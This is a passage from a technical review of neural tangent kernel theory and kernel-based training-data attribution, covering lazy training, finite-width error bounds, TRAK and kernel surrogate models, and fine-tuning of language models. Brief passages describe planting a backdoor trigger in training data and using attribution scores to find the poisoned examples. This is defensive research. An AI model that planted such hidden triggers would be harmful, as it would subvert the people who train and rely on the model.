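where φ is the nonlinear function, and each aⱼ and each entry of wⱼ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For a fixed input x, the output is a sum of n independent random terms with mean zero. By the central limit theorem, its distribution approaches a normal distribution as n grows, and the factor 1/√n keeps the variance constant. The outputs at several inputs approach a joint normal distribution, in which the covariance of f(x) and f(x′) is the average of φ(w·x)φ(w·x′) over random w. A random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution is called a Gaussian process.

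Mosig García et al. trace this result to Neal's 1996 work. In 2018, Matthews et al. and Lee et al. extended it to deep networks, where the same argument applies layer by layer. The result describes untrained networks, so analyzing a trained model also requires knowing how training changes the random function.

### During training: a kernel that stops moving

It may seem odd that a network can learn while its tangent kernel stays fixed, as Jacot and colleagues proved for infinite width. A very simple network shows how this happens:

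f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ aⱼwⱼx

Let every aⱼ and wⱼ start at 1 or −1, with half of the products aⱼwⱼ positive and half negative, so that f starts at 0. Train the network on one example, x = 1 with target y, using gradient descent with very small steps. The tangent kernel of this example with itself is K = (1/n) Σⱼ (aⱼ² + wⱼ²), which starts at 2. The gradient descent equations give

df/dt = K(y − f) and dK/dt = 4f(y − f)/n

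so K² − 4f²/n never changes, and K = 2√(1 + f²/n) throughout training.

Suppose the target is y = 1. At width 100, training moves each weight by about 5% and raises the kernel K by 0.5%. At width 10,000, it moves each weight by about 0.5% and raises K by 0.005%. The wider network changes its output by the same amount by moving more weights, each by less, so its gradients, and therefore its kernel, hardly change.

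In the lazy regime, the weights move so little that the network stays close to its linearisation, the first-order approximation in the weights around their starting values. Width alone doesn't guarantee this. For example, if the target is 10, K rises by 41% in a network of width 100, from 2 to 2√2.

### The prediction at any moment

If the kernel stays fixed, the network's whole training history has a formula. Let X be the training inputs, y their labels and f₀ the network's function before training. Mosig García and colleagues give the solution for squared error and gradient descent with very small steps. In slightly rearranged form, it is

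f_t(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−K(X, X) t)) (y − f₀(X))

Here K(X, X) is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, I is the identity matrix, and t is the step size times the number of steps. After long training the exponential vanishes, leaving the starting function plus a kernel regression on that function's errors.

The eigenvalues of K(X, X) determine how fast the network learns different patterns in the labels. Suppose two training inputs each have a kernel value of 1.01 with themselves and 0.99 with each other. The matrix then has eigenvalue 2 for the average of the two labels and 0.02 for their difference, so the network takes 100 times as long to learn the difference as the average.

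The formula also contains f₀, which doesn't cancel out away from the training data. Two infinitely wide networks that start from different random weights fit the training labels equally well but can give different predictions for a new input. At any point in training, the predictions for that input are normally distributed across random starts. If the starting functions average to zero, the mean of that distribution is the prediction of the kernel regression that starts from zero.

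For a network close enough to the limit, an analyst could use the formula to list the training examples behind a prediction or forecast which labels the network will learn late.

### Not every infinitely wide network is lazy

The kernel froze in the simple network partly because of the factor 1/√n. Suppose we use 1/n instead and make the steps n times larger so that the network still learns at a normal speed. Multiplying the tangent kernel by n to account for the larger steps gives K = 2√(1 + f²). Learning y = 1 now raises K by 41%, regardless of the network's width.

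*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2019) attributes lazy behaviour to how a model scales its output. According to Mosig García and colleagues, later work by Yang and Hu shows that infinitely wide networks cannot learn features under the standard scaling or the one Jacot and colleagues used. Learning features means changing how the hidden activations represent the data. Under other scalings, such as μ-parametrisation, networks keep learning features at any width.

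An analyst cannot infer from a model's width alone that its kernel stayed fixed, because that also depends on how the designers scaled the starting weights, the output and the learning rates.

### What an error bound has to specify

A theorem may guarantee that a network's error relative to the limit is "of order 1/n". Before applying it to a model, an analyst needs to know how the theorem measures error, how much training it covers, what the constants are, and whether the error is for one given network or for a distribution over random initializations.

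The log(n)/n bound that Mosig García and colleagues proved for one hidden layer applies to the squared Wasserstein distance between the distribution of outputs over random starts and the Gaussian limit. This is the smallest average squared difference possible when pairing each network's output with a draw from the limit. It can be zero even when individual networks disagree. For example, if half of all starts lead to an output of 1 and half to −1, the distribution is at distance zero from itself, but two networks picked at random differ by 2 half the time.

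Increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 divides log(n)/n by about 3.3, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 for the unsquared distance. The size of the error at either width can't be calculated from the theorem, which guarantees that suitable constants exist without giving their values.

The bound also depends on the training data, because its main term is divided by the cube of the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel on the training inputs. For the two near-identical inputs above, that eigenvalue is 0.02, so the term is 125,000 times larger than it would be with an eigenvalue of 1. Large datasets often contain near-duplicates, so the bound may be very loose for them even if the network is close to its limit. The theorem also requires a bounded nonlinear function, which excludes the ReLU, although Mosig García and colleagues expect the result to hold for it too.

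The proof first compares the trained network with its own linearisation, then compares the linearisation with the Gaussian limit. The first comparison is closer to what an analyst needs because, for most random initialisations, it bounds the error of an individual network. The term that grows with the eighth power of training time comes from the remaining initialisations, where the proof controls the error much less tightly.

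An analyst who has a network's starting weights can train the linearisation on the same data and compare its predictions with the network's. This measures the error for that network directly, with no unknown constants. Checking the distributional claim requires many networks. Mosig García and colleagues trained 10,000 networks at each width from 2 to 256, all on a single training example, and found that the distance fell steadily as width increased.

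### Depth works against width

Most of these theorems hold the depth fixed while the width grows. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, let both vary in fully connected ReLU networks. They measured how much the kernel value K(x, x) varies across random starts by comparing the average of its square with the square of its average. A ratio of 1 means no variation. For depth d and width n, they proved that

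average of K(x, x)² / (average of K(x, x))² ≈ exp(5d/n)

where ≈ means equal up to constant factors. The exponential is 1.05 for a network with 10 layers of width 1,000, and 148 for one that is as deep as it is wide. Because of the unknown factors, these numbers show only how fast the variation grows, not its actual size. But they do show that adding width doesn't help if depth grows in proportion. A network with 100 layers of width 1,000 has the same exponent as one with 10 layers of width 100.

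Depth also makes the kernel change more during training. Hanin and Nica calculated the average relative change in K(x, x) after one gradient step on x. For a network with depth d, width n and n₀ inputs, it is d²/(n·n₀) times exp(5d/n), up to constants and the learning rate. Doubling the depth therefore at least quadruples the change. They note that fully connected networks become hard to train when d/n is large, and that typical convolutional networks are much wider than deep, so practical models may avoid the extreme cases.

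*Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2026) uses diagrams from particle physics to calculate a correction to the infinite-width kernel. The correction is inversely proportional to the network's width. For a four-layer network with a smooth activation function, the corrected kernel closely matched the average kernel of 100,000 random networks at widths above about 20.

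For ReLU networks, Guillen and colleagues prove that the average of K(x, x) equals its infinite-width value at every width. Hanin and Nica show that individual networks can nevertheless be far from that average if they are deep and narrow, so the infinite-width formula can be badly wrong for the one network an analyst has. Both results describe the kernel at or just after the start of training, and a trained network's kernel may have moved much further.

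### Tests at practical widths

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, asked whether networks of the sizes people use behave as the limit predicts. They point out that existing theorems require very wide layers even for modest depths. One requires the width to grow with the sixth power of the depth, so doubling the number of layers multiplies the required width by 64, and another requires it to grow exponentially.

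One test concerned optimisation. Near the limit, squared error becomes a simple bowl-shaped function of the weights, so methods that use its curvature should reach the bottom quickly. An earlier theorem guarantees this for one such method, natural gradient descent, if the smallest eigenvalue of the empirical tangent kernel on the training data is positive and the network's gradients stay nearly constant within a certain distance of the starting weights.

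Wenger and colleagues checked the second condition by moving the weights to random points at that distance and scoring how much the gradients changed. The theorem requires a score of at most 0.5. A network with one hidden layer and 16 training examples scored above 0.5 even at a width of 10 million. The theoretical bound on the change shrinks only with the sixth root of the width, so halving the bound requires a network 64 times wider. Deeper networks also failed. A ten-layer convolutional network trained on 400 small photographs exceeded the threshold by many orders of magnitude, and using more photographs raised the score further.

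These failures mean the guarantee doesn't apply, but they don't measure how well a linearisation predicts the trained network. The guarantee requires stable gradients throughout a region, while training follows a single path that may end well inside it. Natural gradient descent could also work well for reasons the theorem doesn't cover.

Wenger and colleagues more directly compared a three-layer network of width 128, a common choice for regression problems, with its infinite-width limit. The network's predictions and uncertainty estimates were very different from the limit's, and making the network ten times wider reduced the differences only a little. They also studied algorithms that use the kernel to estimate uncertainty, and the tendency of networks to forget old tasks when they learn new ones. They conclude that here too, assumptions based on the limit neither predicted what networks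 did nor improved the algorithms. They tested only the scaling that Jacot and colleagues used. They allow that the algorithms can perform well, but argue that the limit is a poor explanation when they do.

### Does linearised attention need a width of 10²⁴?

*Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (Minoza, Medina and Ibañez, 2026) puts the width needed to approach the kernel limit above 10²⁴ for MNIST digits and above 10²⁹ for CIFAR-10 photographs. For comparison, GPT-3 has a width of 12,288.

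The layer behind these numbers is unlike attention in a language model. It replaces each image xᵢ with

Σₖ (xᵢ·xₖ) xₖ

where the sum runs over the entire training set. Ordinary attention combines the tokens of one input using trained matrices, whereas this layer combines an image with every training image and has no weights to train. The result, rescaled to length one, goes into a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

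Since the training set is fixed, the layer multiplies every image by the same matrix, Σₖ xₖxₖᵀ. The model is therefore an ordinary ReLU network applied to preprocessed images. Minoza and colleagues derive its infinite-width kernel, so the question is how wide the network must be for that kernel to describe it.

Their answer depends on G, the matrix of inner products between training images. The ratio of its largest to its smallest positive eigenvalue, κ, is about 1,200 for MNIST. The layer cubes every eigenvalue of G, and so it also cubes the ratio, to about 1.7 billion. With N training images, width n, and λ₁ and λᵣ as the largest and smallest positive eigenvalues of G, the proof then has three steps:

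1. The finite network's kernel differs from the limiting kernel by at most a constant times λ₁³√(N log N / n).
2. The smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel is at least λᵣ³/2.
3. The difference is therefore small compared with that eigenvalue once n is much larger than κ⁶ N log N, which is about 2 × 10²⁴ for MNIST.

This argument can show only that such a width is sufficient. Minoza and colleagues state that the width must be at least this large, but proving that would require a lower bound on the error of narrower networks, and step 1 gives only an upper bound.

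For MNIST, the proof doesn't establish sufficiency either. The dataset has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so G has at most 784 positive eigenvalues and the rest are zero. The inequality behind step 2 uses the smallest eigenvalue, so its lower bound is zero. The proof uses the smallest positive eigenvalue instead, but this substitution isn't valid.

The comparison with an ordinary ReLU network is also questionable. Minoza and colleagues treat this network as their example of one that converges, but they remark that it needs a width of around κ² N log N. For MNIST, that is about 10¹², which is also far beyond any practical width.

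They trained networks of different widths and measured how far each network's predictions were from those of its infinite-width limit. These measurements are more informative than the theorem.

| Dataset | Model | Width 16 | Width 1,024 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ReLU network | 45.1 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| MNIST | With attention layer | 10.3 | 33.3 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU network | 246.2 | 101.7 | 56.9 |
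| CIFAR-10 | With attention layer | 3.7 | 10.4 | 12.6 |

With the attention layer, the distance was larger at width 4,096 than at width 16 on both datasets, which is evidence that these models don't approach the limit over this range of widths. On CIFAR-10, however, the model with attention was closer to its limit than the ReLU network was to its own at every width in the table. Minoza and colleagues trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, while the closed-form prediction assumes plain gradient descent, so some of the distance may come from this difference.

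The choice of distance matters too. Measured by the angle between the finite and infinite kernels, the model with attention did get closer to its limit as the width grew. But the angle ignores the overall size of a kernel's eigenvalues, which affects the distance between predictions. When softmax attention replaced the original layer, the angle was almost zero at every width, but only because the softmax gave nearly equal weight to all the training images. This turned every input into almost the same average image, so the model could no longer distinguish its inputs.

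### How stable are the influence scores?

Minoza and colleagues also warn that the gap from the limit undermines methods such as TRAK, which use a kernel approximation to score training examples. To test how stable such scores are, they estimated from the empirical tangent kernel how removing each training example would change the error on a test image. They took the 10% of examples with the highest scores, altered each slightly (by at most 0.03 per pixel) to mislead the network, and counted how many switched between helpful and harmful.

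With all ten classes, the share that flipped on MNIST was 28.9% for the model with attention and 3.3% for the ReLU network. On CIFAR-10, the shares were 19.1% and 3.1%. But with only two CIFAR-10 classes, cars and planes, the model with attention flipped slightly less often (14.0%, against 15.5% for the ReLU network). The paper attributes this to a smaller κ for these images.

High flip rates are a good reason not to delete training examples because of a single set of scores. They are weaker evidence that the scores are wrong, because Minoza and colleagues calculated the effect of removing an example from the kernel and did not retrain the network. An altered image may really have a different effect on training. High flip rates are also not specific to attention. After the ReLU network was trained on deliberately misleading images, its flip rate on MNIST rose from 3.3% to 43.4%, slightly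 above the 42.2% for the model with attention after the same training.

### An estimator that reads one network's weights

The Gaussian-process limit describes how the output for a fixed input varies across random weights, but an analyst usually wants to know how the output of one network varies across inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, 2026) presents an algorithm that uses the weights of a given fully connected network to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs, without running any inputs through the network.

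The average output of a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs has an exact formula. If the network's inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, a unit's input z = w·x is normal with standard deviation ‖w‖, and the average of ReLU(z) is ‖w‖/√(2π), or about 0.4‖w‖. For any weights, the network's average output is the sum of these unit averages, each multiplied by the unit's output weight.

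In deeper networks, the values that enter later layers are no longer exactly normal, but they are close to normal if the network is wide and its weights are random, because each value is then a sum of many weakly related terms. The algorithm passes means and covariances from layer to layer, along with higher-order cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from normal. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives an average squared error proportional to 1/n^K.

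Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed depth and a sufficiently small target error, the algorithm is faster than random sampling by a factor proportional to the width. They also tested it on random ReLU networks of width 256. With the same amount of computation, its squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for those with four. With eight, the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling.

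The algorithm did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often an output unit exceeded a threshold, with about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take. That many samples are almost useless for estimating the probability of events much rarer than one in 5,695, but the algorithm's relative error was below 30% even for events 100 times rarer than that.

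Although the algorithm reads one network's weights, its guarantee is an average over networks with independent random weights. Training can produce weights that almost never occur at random. Suppose training makes a unit in the second layer add ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), where z is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum is |z|, which exceeds 3 with probability 0.27%. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance as |z| exceeds 3 with probability about 0.013%, so an estimate that assumes a normal distribution would be about 20 times too low. Higher-order cumulants could reduce this error, but the theorem does not bound it.

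Wu and colleagues used the algorithm to train a small network to imitate a random one, and it worked slightly less well than ordinary gradient descent with a similar amount of computation. They suggest that the estimates may get worse once training has made the weights less random. To handle trained networks, they propose separating the weights into a structured part that training selected and a random remainder. They expect this separation to require a record of the training run.

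Until someone does that, an analyst can run the algorithm on a trained network and compare the result with random sampling. This would be a reasonable check for an ordinary average, which sampling estimates well. The check would be much harder for an event that happens once in a billion inputs, where an alternative to sampling would be most useful.

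## Can a kernel approximation identify the training examples behind a prediction?

Networks of practical width can be far from the infinite-width limit, so developers of attribution tools use the empirical tangent kernel at the trained weights, which reflects the features the network has learned. The limit motivates this method, but no theorem guarantees that kernel regression with this kernel reproduces the network's predictions. Experiments are therefore needed to show how well the method works on a given model.

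### How TRAK scores a training example

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that estimates counterfactual influence, which is how a model's output would change if training left out a particular example. For a classifier, the output is the log-odds f = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The usual training loss, −log p, equals log(1 + exp(−f)), which is the loss of logistic regression. If f were linear in the weights, training the network would be logistic regression, and statisticians have a formula that approximates the effect of removing an example from a logistic regression.

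TRAK has five steps:

1. Linearise the model around its trained weights θ*, so that f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*)·(θ − θ*). The gradient ∇f(z; θ*) now acts as the input to a logistic regression.
2. Multiply each gradient by the same random matrix to get a short vector φ(z) with k entries. The full gradient has one entry per weight, but inner products between the short vectors are roughly proportional to the tangent kernel.
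3. Apply the leave-one-out formula to get a score for each training example zᵢ.
4. Repeat this for several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and average the results. This smooths out differences that come from the random seed, which no training example can explain.
5. Shrink every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set the smallest scores to exactly zero.

For a single model, the score from step 3 is

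score(z, zᵢ) = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(zᵢ) (1 − pᵢ)

where the rows of Φ are the projected gradients of the training examples, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the correct class of example i. Park and colleagues left out two parts of the classical formula that had little effect in their tests. The inverse matrix reduces the scores of examples that resemble many others, much as the coefficients do in kernel regression.

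Suppose k = 1 and three training examples have φ = 2, 1 and 1, so ΦᵀΦ = 6. The model gives their correct classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.99. For a test input with φ = 1, the scores are 0.033, 0.083 and 0.0017. The second and third examples are equally similar to the test input, but the second scores 50 times as high because the model fits it much worse.

### Testing the scores by retraining

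Park and colleagues judge attribution methods by the linear datamodeling score. They draw 100 random subsets, each half the size of the training set, train five models on each subset, and average the five outputs for each test example. The attribution method predicts that average by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual averages across the subsets, averaged over test examples. It is 1 if the method always ranks the subsets correctly and around 0 if its rankings are no better than random.

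With 100 models and k = 4,000, TRAK scored 0.355 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10. A version that needs less compute, with k = 1,000, scored 0.100 for models trained for one epoch and 0.308 for models trained for 25. This suggests that the kernel of a trained network is more informative than the kernel near the start of training.

Datamodels, an older method, fit the scores directly to the results of thousands of training runs. TRAK predicted outputs about as well with less than a hundredth of the computation. When Park and colleagues compared the two methods' scores for individual CIFAR-10 training images, the rank correlation was only 0.26. Datamodel scores are estimates, so some of the disagreement may come from their errors. The linear datamodeling score is also a weak test of individual scores, because each prediction adds up the scores of half the training set and errors on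 individual examples can cancel out.

Random variation between training runs also lowers the score. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) found that on CIFAR-10, changing the random seed causes 3.43 times as much variance in the output as changing the training subset. Even after averaging five models, this divides the correlation by √(1 + 3.43/5), or about 1.3. For BERT on a question-answering task, the ratio is 0.19 and the correlation falls by only about 2%. The same method could therefore score lower on CIFAR-10 than on the BERT task even if its predictions were equally good.

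Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining tests the top of the list more directly. Park and colleagues did this for CLIP, a type of model that matches images with captions. Removing the 400 highest-scoring examples for a given image-caption pair, less than 0.5% of the training set, lowered the similarity between the image and caption by 0.36. Removing the 400 examples whose CLIP representations were most similar to the pair's lowered it by 0.11.

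### How large is the error at each step?

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares TRAK's score with the true influence of training example i, which is the change in output after refitting the model without that example. The paper analyses two extreme cases. The influence should be strong when the test point is a copy of example i and weak when the test point is independent of the training data.

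In the table, n is the number of training examples and d is the number of weights. B is the length of the vector of true weights, which is large in a large model. The entries are orders of magnitude and omit constants and slowly growing factors.

| Quantity | Test point is a copy of example i | Test point is independent |
|---|---|---|
| True influence | B²/n | B/n |
| Error from linearising | B²/n | B/n |
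| Error from the leave-one-out formula | B²/n^1.5 | B/n^1.5 |
| Score after projection | (B²/n) · (k/d) | (B/n) · √(k/d) |

The error from the leave-one-out formula is smaller than the influence by a factor of about √n, so it is negligible for large datasets. The error from linearising can be as large as the influence itself, and adding data doesn't shrink it relative to the influence.

A model with one weight shows why. Suppose it outputs w for 100 examples with target 2, and w² for another 100 with target 0.5. The weight with the smallest squared error is w = 1. Removing one example with target 2 lowers the best weight by 0.0017, but the linearised model predicts a drop of 0.0020, which is about 20% too large. With ten times as many examples, both drops are ten times smaller and the prediction is still about 20% too large. The linearisation ignores the curvature of w², which affects how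 far the weight moves regardless of how much data there is.

In a model with many weights, this error can differ from one example to the next, so TRAK doesn't preserve exact rankings and can swap examples with similar influence. However, strong influences are about B times as large as weak ones, and Tong and colleagues prove that linearising preserves this gap. If the test point is only partly correlated with a training example, the influence shrinks in proportion to the correlation, but the example still stands out if the correlation is strong enough.

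Projection can close the gap because it shrinks strong scores to k/d of their size but weak ones only to √(k/d). The two stay apart only if k is much larger than d/B². Tong and colleagues simulated a three-class classifier with 200 weights and divided the 5th percentile of the strong influences by the 95th percentile of the weak ones. A ratio above 1 means the two groups barely overlap.

| Stage | Ratio |
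|---|---|
| True influence | 1.66 |
| After linearising | 1.49 |
| After the leave-one-out formula | 1.49 |
| Projected to 75% of d | 1.42 |
| Projected to 50% | 1.11 |
| Projected to 25% | 0.89 |
| Projected to 10% | 0.42 |

Averaging the scores of M models helps because only M × k then has to be much larger than d/B². TRAK, however, averages the factor 1 − pᵢ separately from the rest of the formula, which leaves an error in the size of the scores that adding models doesn't remove. The gap between strong and weak influences remains despite this error.

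### More weights than examples

These theorems apply only when there are fewer weights than training examples. With more weights than examples, many settings may fit the data equally well. An example's influence is then poorly defined, because it compares the best weights with and without that example, and neither set of weights is unique.

Fine-tuned language models usually have far more weights than examples. Vary and colleagues applied TRAK to GPT-2 small (d = 124 million weights) after fine-tuning it on n = 4,656 passages, and projected the gradients to k = 2,048 entries. The theorems don't apply in such cases, but TRAK still returns scores because it only has to invert a k × k matrix, so its output doesn't show the problem. Even if the theorems did apply, B² would have to be much larger than d/k, which is about 60,000, while the theorems assume that B² is smaller than n. In pretraining,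 a model may see more tokens than it has weights, but the theorems also assume independent examples, and neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent.

Tong and colleagues outline a version for models trained with a penalty on large weights. The penalty makes the necessary matrices invertible. They expect projection to shrink the scores in the same way but leave a full analysis to future work. So for language models there is no guarantee that strong influences stand out, and the evidence has to come from experiments.

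### Replacing the network with a kernel model

An analyst can also use the same kernel to build a simpler model and explain that model instead of the network. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, add up the tangent kernels of all the output classes and rescale the result so that identical inputs have similarity 1. They then train a linear classifier on each example's similarities to all the training examples. The classifier's score for a class is a sum with one term per training example, so an analyst can see exactly how much each training example contributes. These contributions explain the network's prediction only to the extent that the classifier and the network agree.

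Engel and colleagues test whether the kernel model and the neural network agree by using Kendall's τ to compare the probabilities that the two models give to the correct class across the test set. Equal accuracy wouldn't show agreement, because they could make mistakes on different inputs.

| Network | Data | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST, two classes | +0.03 | 0.71 |
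| Convolutional | MNIST, two classes | −0.2 | 0.86 |
| Convolutional | CIFAR, two classes | −2.1 | 0.71 |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST, two classes | −2.2 | 0.88 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | −0.28 | 0.78 |
| ResNet34 | CIFAR-10 | −0.29 | 0.79 |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | −0.4 | 0.70 |
| BERT | Grammaticality of sentences | −0.1 | 0.78 |

A τ of 0.70 means that the kernel model and the network put about 85% of pairs of test inputs in the same order. That is close agreement, but some of it probably arises because both models learned the same labels. Close agreement also doesn't establish that the list of training examples is right. On ResNet18, a kernel built from the network's activations reached almost the same τ (0.77), but the images it rated most similar tended to share background pixels, while those the tangent kernel rated most similar tended to have similar content.

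Engel and colleagues found no prediction dominated by a few training images. The bulk of the training set accounted for most of each score, so they warn that showing only the top few images can mislead. They suspect that rescaling the kernel spreads the scores out. TRAK's last step assumes the opposite, that only a few examples matter for each prediction. The finding and the assumption could both be right, because the two methods measure different things. An example may be one of thousands with similar shares of the kernel model's score and still be one of the few whose removal would change the network's output.

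Finding a planted pattern was much easier than reproducing the network. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabeled them as one chosen class. They flagged a test image as poisoned if at least three of its five most similar training images had the square. With the rescaled kernel, this rule caught every poisoned test image, and 99.99% of the flagged images were poisoned. The kernel without rescaling did almost as well, although its τ on the poisoned images was only 0.125.

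### How do the methods compare on language models?

Park and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million weights, on short texts and tried to identify which texts it had learned particular facts from. BM25, a search method that compares words without using the model, was much better than TRAK at finding texts that state the fact. But retraining without the texts TRAK selected lowered accuracy on those facts by 34%, compared with 10% for the texts BM25 selected and 12% for all the texts labelled as stating the fact. The texts that caused an answer can therefore differ from the texts that support it. For example, a model may learn that someone from Korea is Korean partly from a text stating that someone from Bulgaria is Bulgarian.

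Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoid some of this ambiguity by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. For a fact taught by N documents, they measure the share of those documents that rank among the N highest-scoring. When N rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. The share for EK-FAC, which approximates the effect of removing an example differently, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions reduced TRAK's share to almost zero. In a second task, with invented rules for sorting objects, no gradient-based method scored above 0.32. BM25 did well throughout, helped by distinctive words in the documents.

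The fall with N may partly occur because the test doesn't match what TRAK estimates. If fifty documents state the same fact, removing any one of them changes little, so a low score for that document can be a correct estimate of its counterfactual influence. An analyst who wants to find all the sources of a fact needs to know the effect of removing them together.

Yu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to a factor of 1 − p in the gradient, where p is the probability the model assigns to a token. The gradient of the usual loss on that token equals, up to sign, 1 − p times the gradient of its log-odds, so a token the model predicts confidently contributes almost nothing, even if it contains the fact. Averaging over a whole document then dilutes the contribution of the few informative tokens. Dropping the factor and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct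 documents by 35 to 72 percentage points for six methods.

Dropping 1 − p also helped in retraining experiments on the benchmark that Park and colleagues had used. At the largest number of removed documents, accuracy fell by 40% instead of 8% for TRAK. For EK-FAC, dropping the factor and also selecting tokens increased the fall from 30% to 46%. The factor belongs in the formula for removing a single example, but its current value probably understates the effect of removing all the documents about a fact, because without them the model would no longer predict the key tokens confidently. Standard TRAK's 8% is also much lower than the 34% in the earlier experiment, which suggests that its results are sensitive to the set-up.

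### Which questions can the scores answer?

An analyst first has to choose which output to explain, and this choice can matter as much as the attribution method. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tests whether attribution methods can find training examples that planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a language model's behaviour. Comparing gradients of the loss on the whole response ranked a planted example above an ordinary one only 45% of the time, worse than chance. The same method did so 73% of the time when the output was the margin between possible answers.

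Different methods also give very different rankings. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods, not including TRAK, on seven fine-tuned language models. Methods based on different kinds of information, such as gradients and shared words, agreed little on the full ranking, and even similar methods agreed only moderately. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods can still perform similarly in practice because they agree on which of two documents matters more. However, Kendall's τ, which compares full rankings, is itself calculated from agreement on pairs. A τ of 0.2 means that two methods order 60% of pairs the same way, so methods can agree on more than half of the pairs and still produce very different rankings.

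Kernel scores are therefore best suited to finding a small group of examples that might have a strong effect, such as mislabelled or planted ones. The analyst can then remove the group, retrain the model several times, and compare the effect with that of removing a group selected by BM25 and a random group of the same size. The scores can also roughly predict how an output varies when the model is trained on different large random subsets of the training data.

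Kernel approximations can't reliably show which of two moderately influential examples matters more, or how much an output would change without a particular example. A low score also doesn't rule out that a document contributed to what the model learned, because the model may have learned the same thing from other documents. Someone who wants to delete every source from which a model learned a fact should therefore search for further copies by their wording, and check after retraining that the model can no longer produce the fact.

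## Can a kernel predict fine-tuning and reveal learned features?

Most language models in use were trained in at least two stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and changes them a great deal. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a narrower task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. A kernel approximation is more likely to describe fine-tuning than pretraining, because the weights usually move much less. Where the approximation is accurate, an analyst can apply the formulas for kernel regression to fine-tuning.

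### Why fine-tuning can be nearly linear

If a network's output on some input is w² and pretraining raises w from 0.1 to 1, the output rises by 0.99, but the linearisation at the starting weight, where the slope is 0.2, predicts a rise of only 0.18. If fine-tuning then raises w from 1 to 1.05, the output rises by 0.1025, and the linearisation at w = 1 predicts 0.1. In both cases the error is the square of the change in w, so it is negligible when the change is small.

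The relevant kernel is the empirical tangent kernel at the pretrained weights. It is computed from the network's gradients, which reflect the features learned in pretraining. The approximation therefore holds even if pretraining wasn't lazy, as long as fine-tuning leaves those features mostly unchanged.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) explains why small changes to the parameters may be enough. To classify a film review, one can add the prompt "It was ___." and compare the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible". The task then becomes filling in a missing word, which the model learned to do in pretraining. If the model is already nearly right, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is small, so the updates are small too.

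They prove a version of this for infinite width. They assume that wider pretrained models come closer to solving the task before any fine-tuning, and that the error vanishes in the limit. Under this assumption and some technical conditions, fine-tuning becomes linear in the limit and the kernel stays fixed. Like the theorem for random starting weights, this result doesn't estimate the error for a model of a particular size. The assumption is also strong, since people usually fine-tune a model on tasks that it doesn't yet do well.

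### Results on fourteen language tasks

Malladi and colleagues tested the idea on RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million weights, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. They applied three criteria:

- The kernel solves a task if kernel regression reaches at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's score.
- Linearisation holds if the linearised model, given the fine-tuned weights, recovers at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
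- The kernel counts as fixed if the average relative distance between its entries before and after fine-tuning is below 2.

The kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of these also met the other two criteria. The table gives test accuracies for some of the tasks, with 64 examples per label and plain gradient descent.

| Task | Fine-tuned model (%) | Kernel regression (%) |
|---|---|---|
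| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Sentiment of customer reviews (CR) | 94.3 | 93.7 |
| Subjective or objective sentence (Subj) | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 72.8 | 67.3 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

Five tasks, including the last three in the table, consistently failed to show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues suspect the prompts are the cause. The one for TREC is only a blank and a colon, and the one for SNLI can join two sentences ungrammatically with "Maybe". On tasks where the kernel and the fine-tuned model differed by at most 3 percentage points with prompts, removing the prompts widened the gap to as much as 16.

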